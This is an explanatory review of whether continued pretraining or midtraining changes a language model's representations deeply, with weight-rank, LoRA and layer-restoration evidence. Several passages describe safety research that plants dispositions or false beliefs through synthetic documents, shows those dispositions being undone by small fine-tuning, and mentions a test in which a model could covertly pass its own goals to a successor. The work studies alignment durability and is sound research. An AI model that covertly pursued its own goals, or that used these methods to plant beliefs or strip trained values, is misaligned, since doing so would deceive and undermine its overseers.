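# Whether continued pretraining rewrites a language model's internal representations or layers changes on top

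## Continued pretraining and four meanings of a shallow change

Continued pretraining is further training of a finished language model by the same method as its main training run, which is predicting the next word of ordinary documents. Engineers use it to teach a model a new language or a specialist field such as computer code. More recently, AI safety researchers have used it to give a model a value, belief or habit by training it on documents in which that trait appears as a normal part of the world. Few of them can afford to train a large model from the beginning, so they start from a finished one. It remains an open question whether this changes the model as deeply as including the same material in the original training data would have, or makes only a shallow change that later training removes.

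### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an openly released model family, describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose vectors each have 4,096 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. In each layer, attention lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then reworks the vector at each position on its own. Both parts compute mostly by multiplying vectors by weight matrices, which are large grids of numbers, and both add their result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next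 token.

A model's weights change only during training. Activations are the intermediate vectors its layers compute from a particular text, so they differ with every input. Researchers often study a model through its activations, for instance by training a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether the activations contain a given piece of information, such as whether a statement is true.

During pretraining, the model predicts the next token, and the training algorithm computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. The algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The weight update is the change in a weight matrix over some stretch of training, Δ = W_after − W_before.

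### From pretraining to an assistant

The stages are easiest to see in Olmo 3, whose developers published all of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and question answering, then training on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to get the model used to long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not yet act as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct results. Base training took about 47 of 56 days for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. In the earlier OLMo 2 family, pretraining alone used at least 90% of the computation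 that went into the base model.

Continued pretraining adds another round of document training to this sequence. It fits naturally between pretraining and post-training, though many researchers apply it to a model that has already been post-trained.

"Midtraining" overlaps with continued pretraining and has no settled meaning. *OctoThinker* (2025) cites a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, and defines it as a stage that needs more data and computation than post-training but less than pretraining. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for several late phases that change the data quality, learning rate and document length. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines midtraining as keeping some general text in the mix, and treats continued pretraining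 as the limiting case that switches wholly to specialised text. In its experiments with small models (70 and 160 million parameters), after fine-tuning, the models that had kept general text in the mix did better on the target field, which was code or mathematics, and forgot less of their original web text. Mixing in earlier training data for this purpose is called replay.

The use of "midtraining" varies more widely in practice than these definitions do. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, applies midtraining to a finished base model to make it a better software engineer. Safety researchers use the word for far smaller amounts of training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) and OpenAI's research post *How far does alignment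 midtraining generalize?* all take a pretrained model and, before post-training, train it on synthetic documents, which are machine-written texts in ordinary genres that present a chosen fact or value as true. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) train their own base models and use the word for the last stage of that run.

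| Work | Where the stage sits | Tokens | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | After a finished base model | 280 or 500 billion | Mostly natural software data, 10% agent transcripts, 20% replay |
| Tice and colleagues | Second stage of base training | 50 billion | Higher-quality and longer documents; about 1% synthetic in some variants |
| Minder and colleagues | Cooldown at the end of pretraining | Part of a run of 100 or 500 billion | Short first-person reflections on values, inserted into existing documents |
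| Baines and colleagues | After a finished base model | 1 million to 1 billion | Half synthetic documents, half replay |
| OpenAI | Between pretraining and reasoning training | 340 million | Synthetic documents only |
| Li and colleagues | After a finished base model | 41 million in one main test | Synthetic documents about the model's code of conduct |

The largest of these stages has more than ten thousand times as many tokens as the smallest, so a finding about "midtraining" from one row may not apply to another.

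### What the cheap experiment has to show

The safety work in the table targets dispositions, which are stable tendencies to choose one kind of action, or express one kind of value, across situations. For example, Li and colleagues trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on documents about how the model should behave. One set of documents explained a taste for certain cheeses by the value of affordability, and the other explained the same taste by attachment to American culture. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on chats that expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards the first copy leaned towards the affordable option in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. A general preference for affordable options is a disposition, unlike a preference for cream cheese alone.

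The best way to learn what such training data do would be to include them from the start of pretraining and compare the result with an otherwise identical model trained without them. Tice and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models and documents about how AI systems behave. In one of their test questions, the model designs its successor and can either pass on its developers' goals or covertly pass on its own. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. At the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use in their own accounts, one variant with one random seed costs $40,000, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat runs with other seeds.

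Their late variant added only 1 billion tokens, half synthetic and half replay, to a model that had already trained on 550 billion. The group labels this the final 1% of base training, but by token count it is closer to 0.2%. If cost scales with tokens, the extra training takes about 36 chip-hours and costs about $70. Post-training is an additional cost in both cases. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* that a researcher who edits the documents must rerun all of post-training before measuring the effect.

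A saving of this size changes who can do the research, but the cheaper experiment can replace the full one only if late training produces the same kind of change as early training. Similar scores on one test do not establish that, because two models may answer a questionnaire alike and one of them may still lose the trait in the next round of training. The direct comparisons so far differ. Tice and colleagues found that the late variant ended up close to the from-the-start one, while Minder and colleagues found weaker adherence to a written set of values when the same material arrived only at the end. Minder and colleagues worry that values which arrive after pretraining may be "a thin overlay". Testing this requires a definition of "thin", which researchers use, like "shallow", for at least four different things.

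### Four meanings of "shallow"

Some mean that the weight update is small, or that it has low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can move a vector. LoRA, a popular and efficient fine-tuning method, forces low rank by writing Δ as the product of two thin matrices. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 LoRA update has only 131,072 adjustable numbers, less than 1% of the total, and can move vectors in at most 16 directions. Size and rank can both be measured using only the weights before and after training. The relative size of the update is the size of Δ divided by the size of the original matrix. To measure rank, one uses a singular value decomposition, which breaks Δ into separate directions ordered by strength. The effective rank is the number of these directions, starting from the strongest,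 that account for 90% of Δ's squared size.

A change that is shallow by rank can still alter beliefs unrelated to its training data. Nutter and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the weight update low-rank, to train Qwen3-14B, a post-trained 14-billion-parameter model, on synthetic documents that mention invented companies and people. They then asked the model whether various entities were real or fictional and measured the probabilities it gave. Average belief in the invented entities rose from 25% to 95%. The probability the model gave to Harry Potter being real also rose, from 1% to 55%, although the documents had nothing to do with him. Weight measurements also can't compare late training with early training, because a model that received the content from the first step has no earlier version to subtract and therefore no Δ. Comparing the two models requires their activations, their behaviour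 or their response to more training.

"Shallow" can also refer to location, when a change is confined to a few layers. Researchers usually look for this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). They feed the same inputs to two networks, record the activations at each layer, and compare the pattern of similarities among inputs in one network with the pattern in the other. A score of 1 means the patterns match. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) cites Merchant and colleagues (2020), who found that fine-tuning BERT, an early transformer from Google, for particular tasks mainly altered the top layers, those nearest the output.

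CKA locates a difference but cannot show that it matters. To test that, researchers freeze some layers, train the others, and check whether the effect still appears. *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026) does this for continued pretraining of Qwen3-0.6B on Chinese text, comparing training all layers with training only an early block or only a late one. ("Shallow" here has another meaning, near the input.) It reports that training only the early block was effective on Chinese-language benchmarks. So a change confined to part of the network can still carry broad knowledge, though the update within the trained layers need not be small or low-rank. This evidence concerns language and factual knowledge, and doesn't show whether dispositions behave the same way.

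A change may also be shallow in the sense that the old behaviour stays intact underneath it. Researchers call such a change a wrapper, a small transformation that hides or redirects an existing ability without removing it. To test for one, they look for what the training should have displaced, either by applying a probe fitted to the original model or by trying to bring the old behaviour back. Nutter and colleagues ran the same procedure on Qwen3-14B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. In Llama's answers, the gap between the probability it gave to real entities and to famous fictional ones shrank from 86.5 to 50.3 points. Probes fitted to the original Llama still sorted real from fictional almost as well as before, with a score of 82 against 84, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On Qwen the same score fell from 84 to 65. Llama had therefore changed its answers while keeping most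 of the old distinction in its activations, whereas Qwen had lost much of the distinction itself. Llama's old representation did change somewhat, since the probes' scores for real and wholly invented entities moved closer together.

Old content can also survive training that is not shallow in any of the other senses. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) reports on transformers that learned a fragment of an artificial grammar and then the whole grammar, without restricting updates to low rank or a few layers. After the second phase, the models' representations of the fragment were still more similar across random seeds than those of models trained on the full grammar throughout. The fragment's representations had evidently survived the second phase. Artificial grammars are very different from values, and similar activations are only indirect evidence of preserved behaviour.

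For the prospects of cheap experiments, the most practical definition of a shallow change is one that later training quickly undoes. Baines and colleagues provide the clearest example. They trained all the weights of GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about an invented charter for assigning crews to trading runs. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and hiring the cheapest crew led to the same choice. In test cases where the two motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the procedure with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured the cheapest crew, that figure fell to 13%. The conflicting examples amounted to 45,000 or 80,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures). The fine-tuning used LoRA, so a low-rank update reversed the effect of a full-weight one.

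Yet in ordinary conversation the reversed model recited and endorsed the charter about as readily as the unreversed one. The model's knowledge of the charter outlasted the charter's influence on its choices. The setting is artificial, and most conditions used a single seed.

To test durability, researchers train the model further and track how fast the trait fades, compared with a control model that never had it. The result depends on what the further training contains. Baines and colleagues used examples that directly opposed the trait. OpenAI trained a model on documents about misbehaving AI systems, then gave it ordinary reasoning training on mathematics and code with no safety content, and the effects of the documents still tended to disappear. A claim that a trait "survives post-training" should therefore specify the kind and amount of post-training.

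## The size and rank of the weight change

The best-documented measurements of the size and rank of Δ come from models trained further on code, mathematics or a new language, so they apply to values and habits only by analogy.

### Measuring Δ

The usual measure of a matrix's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖Δ‖ = √(Σ Δ_ij²)

A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, whose entries are typically about 0.02 in magnitude, has a norm of about 0.02 × 4,096, or 82. If training moves each entry by about 0.001, the norm of the change, ‖Δ‖, is about 4.1, and its relative size, ‖Δ‖ / ‖W_before‖, is 5%.

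Very different changes can share that 5%. The entries may have moved in a coordinated pattern that pushes a few kinds of input a long way, or each may have moved independently, so that most inputs shift only a little. The singular value decomposition separates these cases by writing Δ as a sum:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₙuₙvₙᵀ

Each term takes the part of the incoming vector that lies along the direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and adds the result along the direction u. The terms run from the largest σ to the smallest. Since ‖Δ‖² equals the sum of the squared singular values, the effective rank is the smallest k for which

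(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ 0.9

For example, a Δ with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has a squared size of 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. The first direction accounts for 82% (9/11) of that and the first two for 91%, so the effective rank is 2 although the full rank is 3.

LoRA computes the weight change as Δ = (α/r)·A·B, where A has r columns, B has r rows, and α is a constant that scales the update. The rank of Δ is therefore at most r, which most users set between 8 and 64. Full training updates every entry freely, so the rank of its Δ is not limited in advance and depends on the training.

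### The rank that full training produces

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed measurements of Δ in continued pretraining. The researchers continued pretraining Meta's base model Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code, and produced models at eight durations, the shortest 0.25 billion tokens. For each shorter duration, they went back to a checkpoint of the long run and retrained the last fifth of that duration with a falling learning rate, so that every model had finished training properly. They then decomposed Δ at every duration.

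For one attention matrix in layer 26, with 4,096 rows and columns, 90% of the squared size of the weight change was spread over about 2,000 directions according to the paper's text, and more than 1,500 according to a figure caption. The original matrix, the trained matrix and the weight change had similar spectra, apart from scale. Even after 0.25 billion tokens, the effective ranks of the weight changes were 10 to 100 times the ranks people usually choose for LoRA, and they grew with more data. The effective ranks were higher in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices, and seemed lower in the first and last layers than in the middle ones.

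An earlier experiment suggests why rank might grow with data. The rank of a sum of two matrices can be as large as the sum of their ranks, so many low-rank changes can add up to a high-rank one. Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023) used this in *ReLoRA* to pretrain small models with less compute. After an initial period of full training, they trained a LoRA update, merged it into the weights, started a fresh one and repeated. In their 350-million-parameter model, three updates of rank 128 could give Δ a rank of at most 384, out of a possible 1,024. The singular values of the result looked more like those of full training than those of a single LoRA update.

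Lialin and colleagues speculate that training is "locally low-rank", meaning that a low-rank update closely approximates the weight change over any short stretch of training, but the change over the whole run needs many directions. If so, the rank of Δ depends partly on how long the model was trained. Their evidence comes from pretraining from scratch, but the same reasoning would apply to continued pretraining of Llama-2-7B on Python code.

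The safety experiments tend to be short. OpenAI's experiment and the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues are both near the bottom of the range that Biderman and colleagues covered. The synthetic documents in the safety experiments also cover only a few themes, whereas a code collection covers thousands of unrelated libraries. The rank of their Δ could well be lower than the Python figures, but we can't tell from those figures.

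### What pure noise looks like

A change spread over 2,000 directions is not necessarily a deep one, because a large matrix of random numbers also spreads over many directions.

Suppose every entry of an n × n matrix is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. When n is large, the singular values spread between 0 and 2s√n in a known pattern. If x = σ/(s√n), the density of x is (1/π)√(4 − x²) for x between 0 and 2. To find the effective rank, look for the cut-off t above which the directions hold 90% of the squared size:

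∫ from t to 2 of x² · (1/π)√(4 − x²) dx = 0.9

This gives t ≈ 0.79. The share of directions above the cut-off is the same integral without the x², or about 0.51. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of pure noise therefore has an effective rank of about 2,090, close to the value for the layer-26 Δ.

Biderman and colleagues make a similar point, writing that there is "nothing extraordinary" about the spectra of full training, since adding a small amount of random noise to a weight matrix produces similar spectra. They demonstrated this with two random 1,000 × 1,000 matrices and no trained model.

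The real Δ contains useful changes, since the model's score on Python problems rose from 15.2% after 0.25 billion tokens to 26.3% after 20 billion, but it may also contain a lot of noise. Each training step depends partly on which documents happen to be in the batch, and that part accumulates like a random walk. The optimiser may add to the noise. Biderman and colleagues used LionW, which moves every weight by the same amount however weak the evidence for moving it, so weights with little bearing on Python keep drifting. Noise would make the effective rank high, but so would learning Python if it takes thousands of small, unrelated adjustments.

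Some of the gap in effective rank between feed-forward and attention matrices may come from their shapes. Llama-2-7B's attention matrices are square, but its feed-forward matrices measure 4,096 by 11,008. Noise in a matrix of that shape has more even singular values than noise in a square one, and its effective rank works out to about 2,900, or 71% of 4,096. Shape can't explain the lower ranks in the first and last layers, because matrices of one type have the same shape at every depth. Those layers do seem to have changed along fewer directions, though that alone doesn't show that the new ability depends on them less.

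Effective rank can also miss the part of a change that matters most. Suppose we add one coordinated direction with a singular value of 1 to the noise matrix with s = 0.001. The noise has a squared size of 4,096² × 0.001², or about 16.8. The added direction contributes 1, about 6% of the new total, and lowers the effective rank only from about 2,090 to about 2,050. Yet the largest singular value of the noise is 2 × 0.001 × √4,096 = 0.128, so the added direction is about eight times stronger than any direction in the noise. It moves a unit-length input that lies along it by 1, while the noise moves a typical unit-length input by about 0.064.

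If a disposition depended only on that one direction, the effective rank of the weight change would still be more than 2,000. A high effective rank does mean that a rank-16 update could not reproduce the change entry by entry. It doesn't establish how many of the directions affect behaviour or how hard the change is to undo, since a LoRA fine-tune was enough to reverse full-weight training in the charter experiment.

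### Learning and forgetting with a limited rank

Another way to test whether the extra directions do anything is to exclude them during training. Biderman and colleagues trained LoRA models at ranks 16, 64 and 256 on the same Python data. They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems in which a program is correct only if it passes every test. They measured forgetting with the average score on three English multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, where a lower score means more forgetting.

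| Training | HumanEval, 0.25B tokens | HumanEval, 4B | HumanEval, 20B | English tests, 0.25B | English tests, 4B | English tests, 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 14.3% | 15.4% | 16.2% | 64.5% | 64.4% | 63.5% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 14.2% | 15.7% | 19.6% | 64.6% | 63.9% | 62.6% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 14.4% | 15.9% | 22.4% | 64.4% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Full training | 15.2% | 21.8% | 26.3% | 62.5% | 59.9% | 54.5% |

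Full training needed 4 billion tokens to reach roughly the same level that rank-256 training reached with 20 billion. By the end, it had also lost about seven points more on the English tests. This suggests that a less constrained update lets the model learn more but also displaces more of what it already knew.

In the mathematics runs, full training learned more than rank 256 without forgetting more. After 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, it scored 29.3% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, against 20.2% for rank 256. Their scores on the English tests were nearly the same, at 61.8% and 61.6%. The mathematical pages contain a great deal of ordinary English, and Biderman and colleagues note that this dataset caused the least forgetting of any they tried. The amount of old ability lost in a high-rank update seems to depend heavily on how much the new data differ from the old.

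The amount of training data also matters. Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, repeated several times. With the weight change limited to rank 256, the models scored 49.8% on HumanEval, about the same as the 49.7% from full training. The same limit had hurt performance when the models trained on billions of tokens of raw code.

LoRA also tends to produce a smaller Δ, so these comparisons change the size of the update as well as its rank. In *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) model the growth of a LoRA update under simplifying assumptions, including that gradients behave like random noise. With the usual starting values and the same learning rate, the average squared entry of the update grows at about r/m times the rate of full training, where r is the rank and m is the width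 of the matrix. For rank 16 and width 4,096, that is 1/256. They checked this directly on a five-layer network of width 400, which is very different from a language model, and found that the LoRA update grew much more slowly than an ordinary one.

The Python runs used the same learning rate, 0.00001, for LoRA and for full training. Biderman and colleagues searched for good learning rates and found that, in the question-and-answer setting, LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full training. Part of the gap in the table may therefore exist because the LoRA runs had not changed the weights enough. The ordering of the three LoRA ranks doesn't show whether this happened, since in the formula of Zhang and colleagues a higher rank also gives a larger update. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) found that the best learning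 rate for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell as the rank rose under one common LoRA setup and stayed roughly constant under two others. A comparison at a single learning rate can therefore favour some ranks over others.

### New directions in the trained matrix

LoRA and full training also affect the original matrix's directions differently. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, studied this partly on the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had released. They decomposed the weight matrix before and after training, rather than Δ, and compared the strongest directions of the trained matrix with all the directions of the original. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They call a direction in the trained matrix an "intruder dimension" if its similarity to every original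 direction is below a chosen threshold.

An intruder lies within the space that the original directions cover. It can still have a low similarity to each of them, because a vector that mixes 4,096 perpendicular directions equally has a similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, to each one. The intruder is new because the original matrix had no single strong direction pointing that way.

At ranks up to 256, LoRA models had intruders, or strong new directions, among the ten strongest directions in their weight matrices. Models from full training almost never did, even with thresholds as loose as 0.6 to 0.9. Full training made small adjustments to the existing directions and left the matrix's main structure in place, although it changes far more numbers than LoRA. For a mathematics model at rank 2,048, the intruders disappeared and LoRA resembled full training. A high-rank change to a matrix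 therefore doesn't necessarily rebuild it.

The intruder directions affected the model's predictions on general text more than its performance on the task it was trained for. Shuttleworth and colleagues took a rank-256 model fine-tuned on mathematics questions, found the strongest intruder in each matrix and cut its strength to 30%. Accuracy on the mathematics test fell by 0.1%, while the damage to the model's predictions on general text shrank by 33.3%. Weakening original directions of similar strength increased the damage. The model was fine-tuned on questions and answers, so these results may not carry over to continued pretraining on documents.

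In the same paper, LoRA models with equal accuracy on the target task forgot very different amounts depending on the learning rate and the scaling constant α. Shuttleworth and colleagues also computed effective rank and found that it was not enough to explain the differences in behaviour. They then trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, on six tasks in a row. Each task added its own intruders to the LoRA version, which forgot the earlier tasks faster than the version with full training. Adding a trait with LoRA and then applying further rounds of LoRA may therefore cause a kind of interference that full training largely avoids, though classification tasks on RoBERTa are very different from values in a chat model.

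### Size and the loss of old abilities

The rank of a weight change doesn't measure how far the weights moved. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) tracked that distance in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*. They trained Llama-2-7B on Basque, a language almost absent from its original training data. One run used only Basque text, and another replaced a fifth of the tokens with English. The Basque-only weights were seven times as far from their starting point as the mixed-data weights after 100 steps, and fifteen times as far after 1,000. The Basque-only weights moved further in their first 10 steps than the mixed-data weights did in all 10,000 steps.

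The two runs ended with similar perplexity on Basque, a measure of next-word error, but scored differently on other tests. One was a set of Basque multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores about 26%. Another, called Copain, contains no natural language. Its prompts give short lists of numbers or letters, each followed by one item from the list, such as the largest, and the model has to infer the rule and apply it to a new list.

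| Llama-2-7B after training on | Perplexity on Basque | Basque questions | Copain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 23.64 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| Basque with 20% English | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| Basque only, LoRA at rank 512 | 3.68 | 28.0% | 39.6% |
| Basque only, with weight averaging | 2.98 | 34.9% | 42.7% |

The Basque-only run lost more than half of its Copain score and barely improved on the Basque questions. LoRA moved the weights even less than adding English did. It kept most of the Copain ability but learned little that helped with the Basque questions. Elhady and colleagues conclude that a model loses old abilities if its weights shift too much and fails to gain new ones if they shift too little. Most of the trouble arose early, since including English for only the first 1,000 steps worked about as well as including it throughout.

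The paper's argument that the size of the weight change itself causes forgetting rests largely on the last row. Weight averaging pulls the weights back towards their earlier values, and it worked without any English. But by the paper's formula, averaging after every step with a decay rate of 0.92 is the same as shortening every step to 8% of its length. The paper's run with the learning rate cut to a tenth should therefore have had nearly the same effect. It ended with a perplexity of 8.29 and a Copain score of 29.4%, both far worse than the averaged run's. Unless the implementation differed from the formula, something other than shorter steps helped the averaged run, and the link between the size of the change and forgetting is weaker than it looks.

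The shift also depends on the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B already handled Basque fairly well, and leaving out the English data lowered its score by less than one point on each test. Synthetic documents written in ordinary English are probably closer to a model's original data than Basque was to Llama 2's, which would mean a smaller Δ and less damage. A small Δ would not show whether the model had adopted the values in the documents.

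### Truncating the change

Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding the weights may take more directions than a task does, and that a low-rank solution might exist even if full training rarely finds it. Their evidence on rank comes from decomposing weights, and from training models with a limit on rank. A more direct test keeps the fully trained model and removes the weaker directions of Δ afterwards. For a chosen k, compute

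Δ_k = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

for each weight matrix, run the model with W_before + Δ_k, and measure its behaviour as k rises from 1 to the full 4,096. If Python ability returned almost entirely at k = 16, the thousands of remaining directions would be mostly noise or irrelevant to that ability. If it returned only as k approached 2,000, the ability would really be spread out.

The comparison needs controls. The 16 strongest directions of a pure-noise matrix hold at most 1.6% of its squared size, so a Δ whose top 16 hold much more than that has structure that can be detected without a behavioural test. Replacing Δ_k with a random matrix that has the same singular values would show whether the particular directions matter or only the size of the change. Adding only the discarded part, Δ − Δ_k, to the original weights would show whether the ability is also present there.

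The singular values of Δ also don't account for how large the model's activations are in each direction. A direction with a small singular value can still have a large effect if activations have a large component along it on nearly every text. To correct for this, one can record the vectors x that enter each matrix on a large sample of text and rank the directions of Δ by how much they change the matrix's output on those vectors. This means taking the singular value decomposition of ΔC^(1/2) instead of Δ, where C is the average of xxᵀ over the sample.

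For a disposition, the test should score knowledge and conduct separately, since the two diverged in the charter experiment and might return at different values of k. If a few directions carried the conduct, anyone who wanted to remove the trait could target them, and later fine-tuning that happened to push against the trait might also alter them. The test requires no new training, only the weights from before and after, which Biderman and colleagues have published for the Python case.

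## Which layers change most

Size and rank describe the change in a single weight matrix, but continued pretraining could change some layers far more than others, as the uneven effective ranks in the Python runs suggest. Researchers have looked for the layers that matter by comparing weights, comparing activations, and undoing or preventing the change in chosen layers. The results can differ between methods, even for the same model.

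### Weights, activations and behaviour

Comparing weights means computing the relative size of each layer's update, ‖Δ‖ / ‖W_before‖. This takes little compute and needs no test inputs, but unimportant weights can change too, so the layer with the largest relative update may have little effect on the model's output.

To compare activations, researchers can use CKA. The old model's vectors at one layer form the rows of a matrix X and the new model's the rows of Y. After the average is subtracted from each column, the linear version of the score is:

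CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

All the norms are Frobenius norms. The CKA score is 1 if Y is a rotated or evenly rescaled copy of X, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. The directions in which activations vary most dominate the score, so CKA can miss a change along a low-variance direction even if the model's behaviour depends on it.

An alternative is singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017. It keeps only the strongest directions of X and of Y, pairs the directions whose values are most correlated across the inputs, and averages the correlations. Stretching the activations along one direction lowers CKA but leaves SVCCA unchanged, as long as it still keeps the same directions.

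Both scores have a weakness that matters for locating a change. Take a network with two layers and activations of only two numbers, and give it four inputs: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In the old model, layer 1 passes these on as they are and layer 2 doubles the second number, so the final activations are (±1, ±2). Now suppose training changes only layer 1, which afterwards triples the first number. The activations become (±3, ±1) after layer 1 and (±3, ±2) after layer 2. Comparing old with new gives

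- after layer 1: 160 / (√32 × √1312) ≈ 0.78
- after layer 2: 400 / (√272 × √1552) ≈ 0.62

Layer 2 looks more changed than layer 1 by CKA, even though its weights did not change. SVCCA gives a similarity of 1 at both layers because the new activations are only stretched versions of the old ones. If the model's answer depends only on the second number in the activation vector, training has not changed any answers. Researchers can isolate one layer's contribution by feeding its old and new versions the same input vectors and comparing the outputs.

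Researchers can directly test how changes to a layer affect behaviour by freezing the layer during training or by restoring its old weights afterwards. The two tests differ because the other layers can adapt to a frozen layer during training, whereas a restored layer is put back among layers that trained with a different version of it.

### Restoring layers after multilingual training

The most detailed restoration experiment comes from Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*. They took Gemma-3-4b, a 4-billion-parameter base model from Google with 34 layers (numbered 0 to 33), and continued pretraining it on 25 billion tokens of web text in 32 languages. The languages came from five families, with 5 billion tokens each. Afterwards they moved the weights θ of a chosen group of layers G back towards their old values and left the other layers as trained:

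θ_G(α) = θ_G,base + α(θ_G,trained − θ_G,base)

Setting α to 0 restores the group completely, and setting it to 1 keeps all of the training.

They tested the models on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, and on translation to and from English, scored with ChrF, which rates out of 100 how closely a translation matches a reference in short runs of characters. Continued pretraining raised the average translation score from 33.3 to 53.7 but lowered average reading accuracy from 69.9% to 60.2%. Restoring the middle 19 layers recovered 7.69 points of reading accuracy, most of the loss. When they varied α in smaller steps, accuracy fell steadily as the middle layers kept more of their training.

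To narrow this down, Ahuja and Blevins restored six neighbouring layers at a time. The changes below are relative to the fully trained model.

| Layers restored | Reading accuracy (points) | Translation (ChrF) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.26 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.75 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.47 |
| 24–29 | −0.3 | −4.28 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.50 |
| 28–33 | +0.7 | −8.00 |

The damage to reading came mainly from changes in the early-middle layers, while the gain in translation depended on changes near the output. The last six layers mattered most for producing the new languages. Restoring those layers lowered translation out of English in all five families, by between 3.6 and 15.8 points.

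The windows in the bottom two rows share five layers, yet restoring layers 27–32 lowered the score more than twice as much as restoring layers 28–33. Layer 27 may be unusually important. But restoring layers 27–32 also leaves layer 33 trained while changing the layers that feed it, so layer 33 receives activations it did not train on. Some of the 18.5-point drop may come from this mismatch rather than from losing the translation skill the restored layers had gained.

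One result suggests that the effect of restoring these layers depends on the training run. Ahuja and Blevins also trained a separate model for each language family. The one for Austronesian languages, such as Indonesian and Filipino, returned empty text for 57.5% of translation prompts (38.9% in a second run). Restoring layers 27–32 cut the 57.5% to 7.0% and raised the translation score from 25.0 to 40.3. In the model trained on all five families, restoring the same six layers had done more harm than any other restoration in the table.

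In the family models, freezing layers 10–15 during training and restoring them afterwards gave nearly the same average reading accuracy, 71.1% and 71.2%, against 69.6% with neither. Next-word prediction in the new languages got slightly worse, with average perplexity rising from 7.30 to about 7.6, compared with 10.19 for the base model. Gemma could evidently make most of its gains in predicting these languages without changing those six layers.

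For translation, restoring layers 5–10 after training raised the family models' average score from 44.1 to 45.2, while freezing them lowered it to 43.1. In the Romance family, restoring raised the score from 54.9 to 56.4 and freezing lowered it to 49.5. Some of the changes to these layers apparently helped the other layers learn, even though the finished model did slightly better without them.

Ahuja and Blevins picked the windows using the same benchmarks on which they reported the gains, which probably inflates the gains a little. They used one model and one amount of text per family. On 22 related languages outside the training data, protecting layers 10–15 improved reading scores by about one point over the unprotected family models, but every family still scored below the base model.

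### Freezing half the network

The Qwen3-0.6B experiment in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* supports training the early layers. Each run used about 262 billion tokens of Chinese text, and the researchers split the network at its midpoint. They tested the models on two sets of Chinese exam questions, C-Eval and CMMLU.

| Layers trained | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.6% | 25.1% |
| Half nearest the input | 29.4% | 28.3% |
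| Half nearest the output | 25.4% | 25.2% |

Both exams offer four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. Two of the three strategies barely beat that, and the best beat it by about four points. The comparison also leaves out the original model, so we can't tell whether training the early layers added knowledge of Chinese or destroyed less of it.

The model with its later half frozen ended with a lower training loss than the model that could update everything. Full training can reach any weights that partial training can, so its higher loss suggests that its optimisation went badly, perhaps because the learning rate didn't suit it. The ranking might change under better settings.

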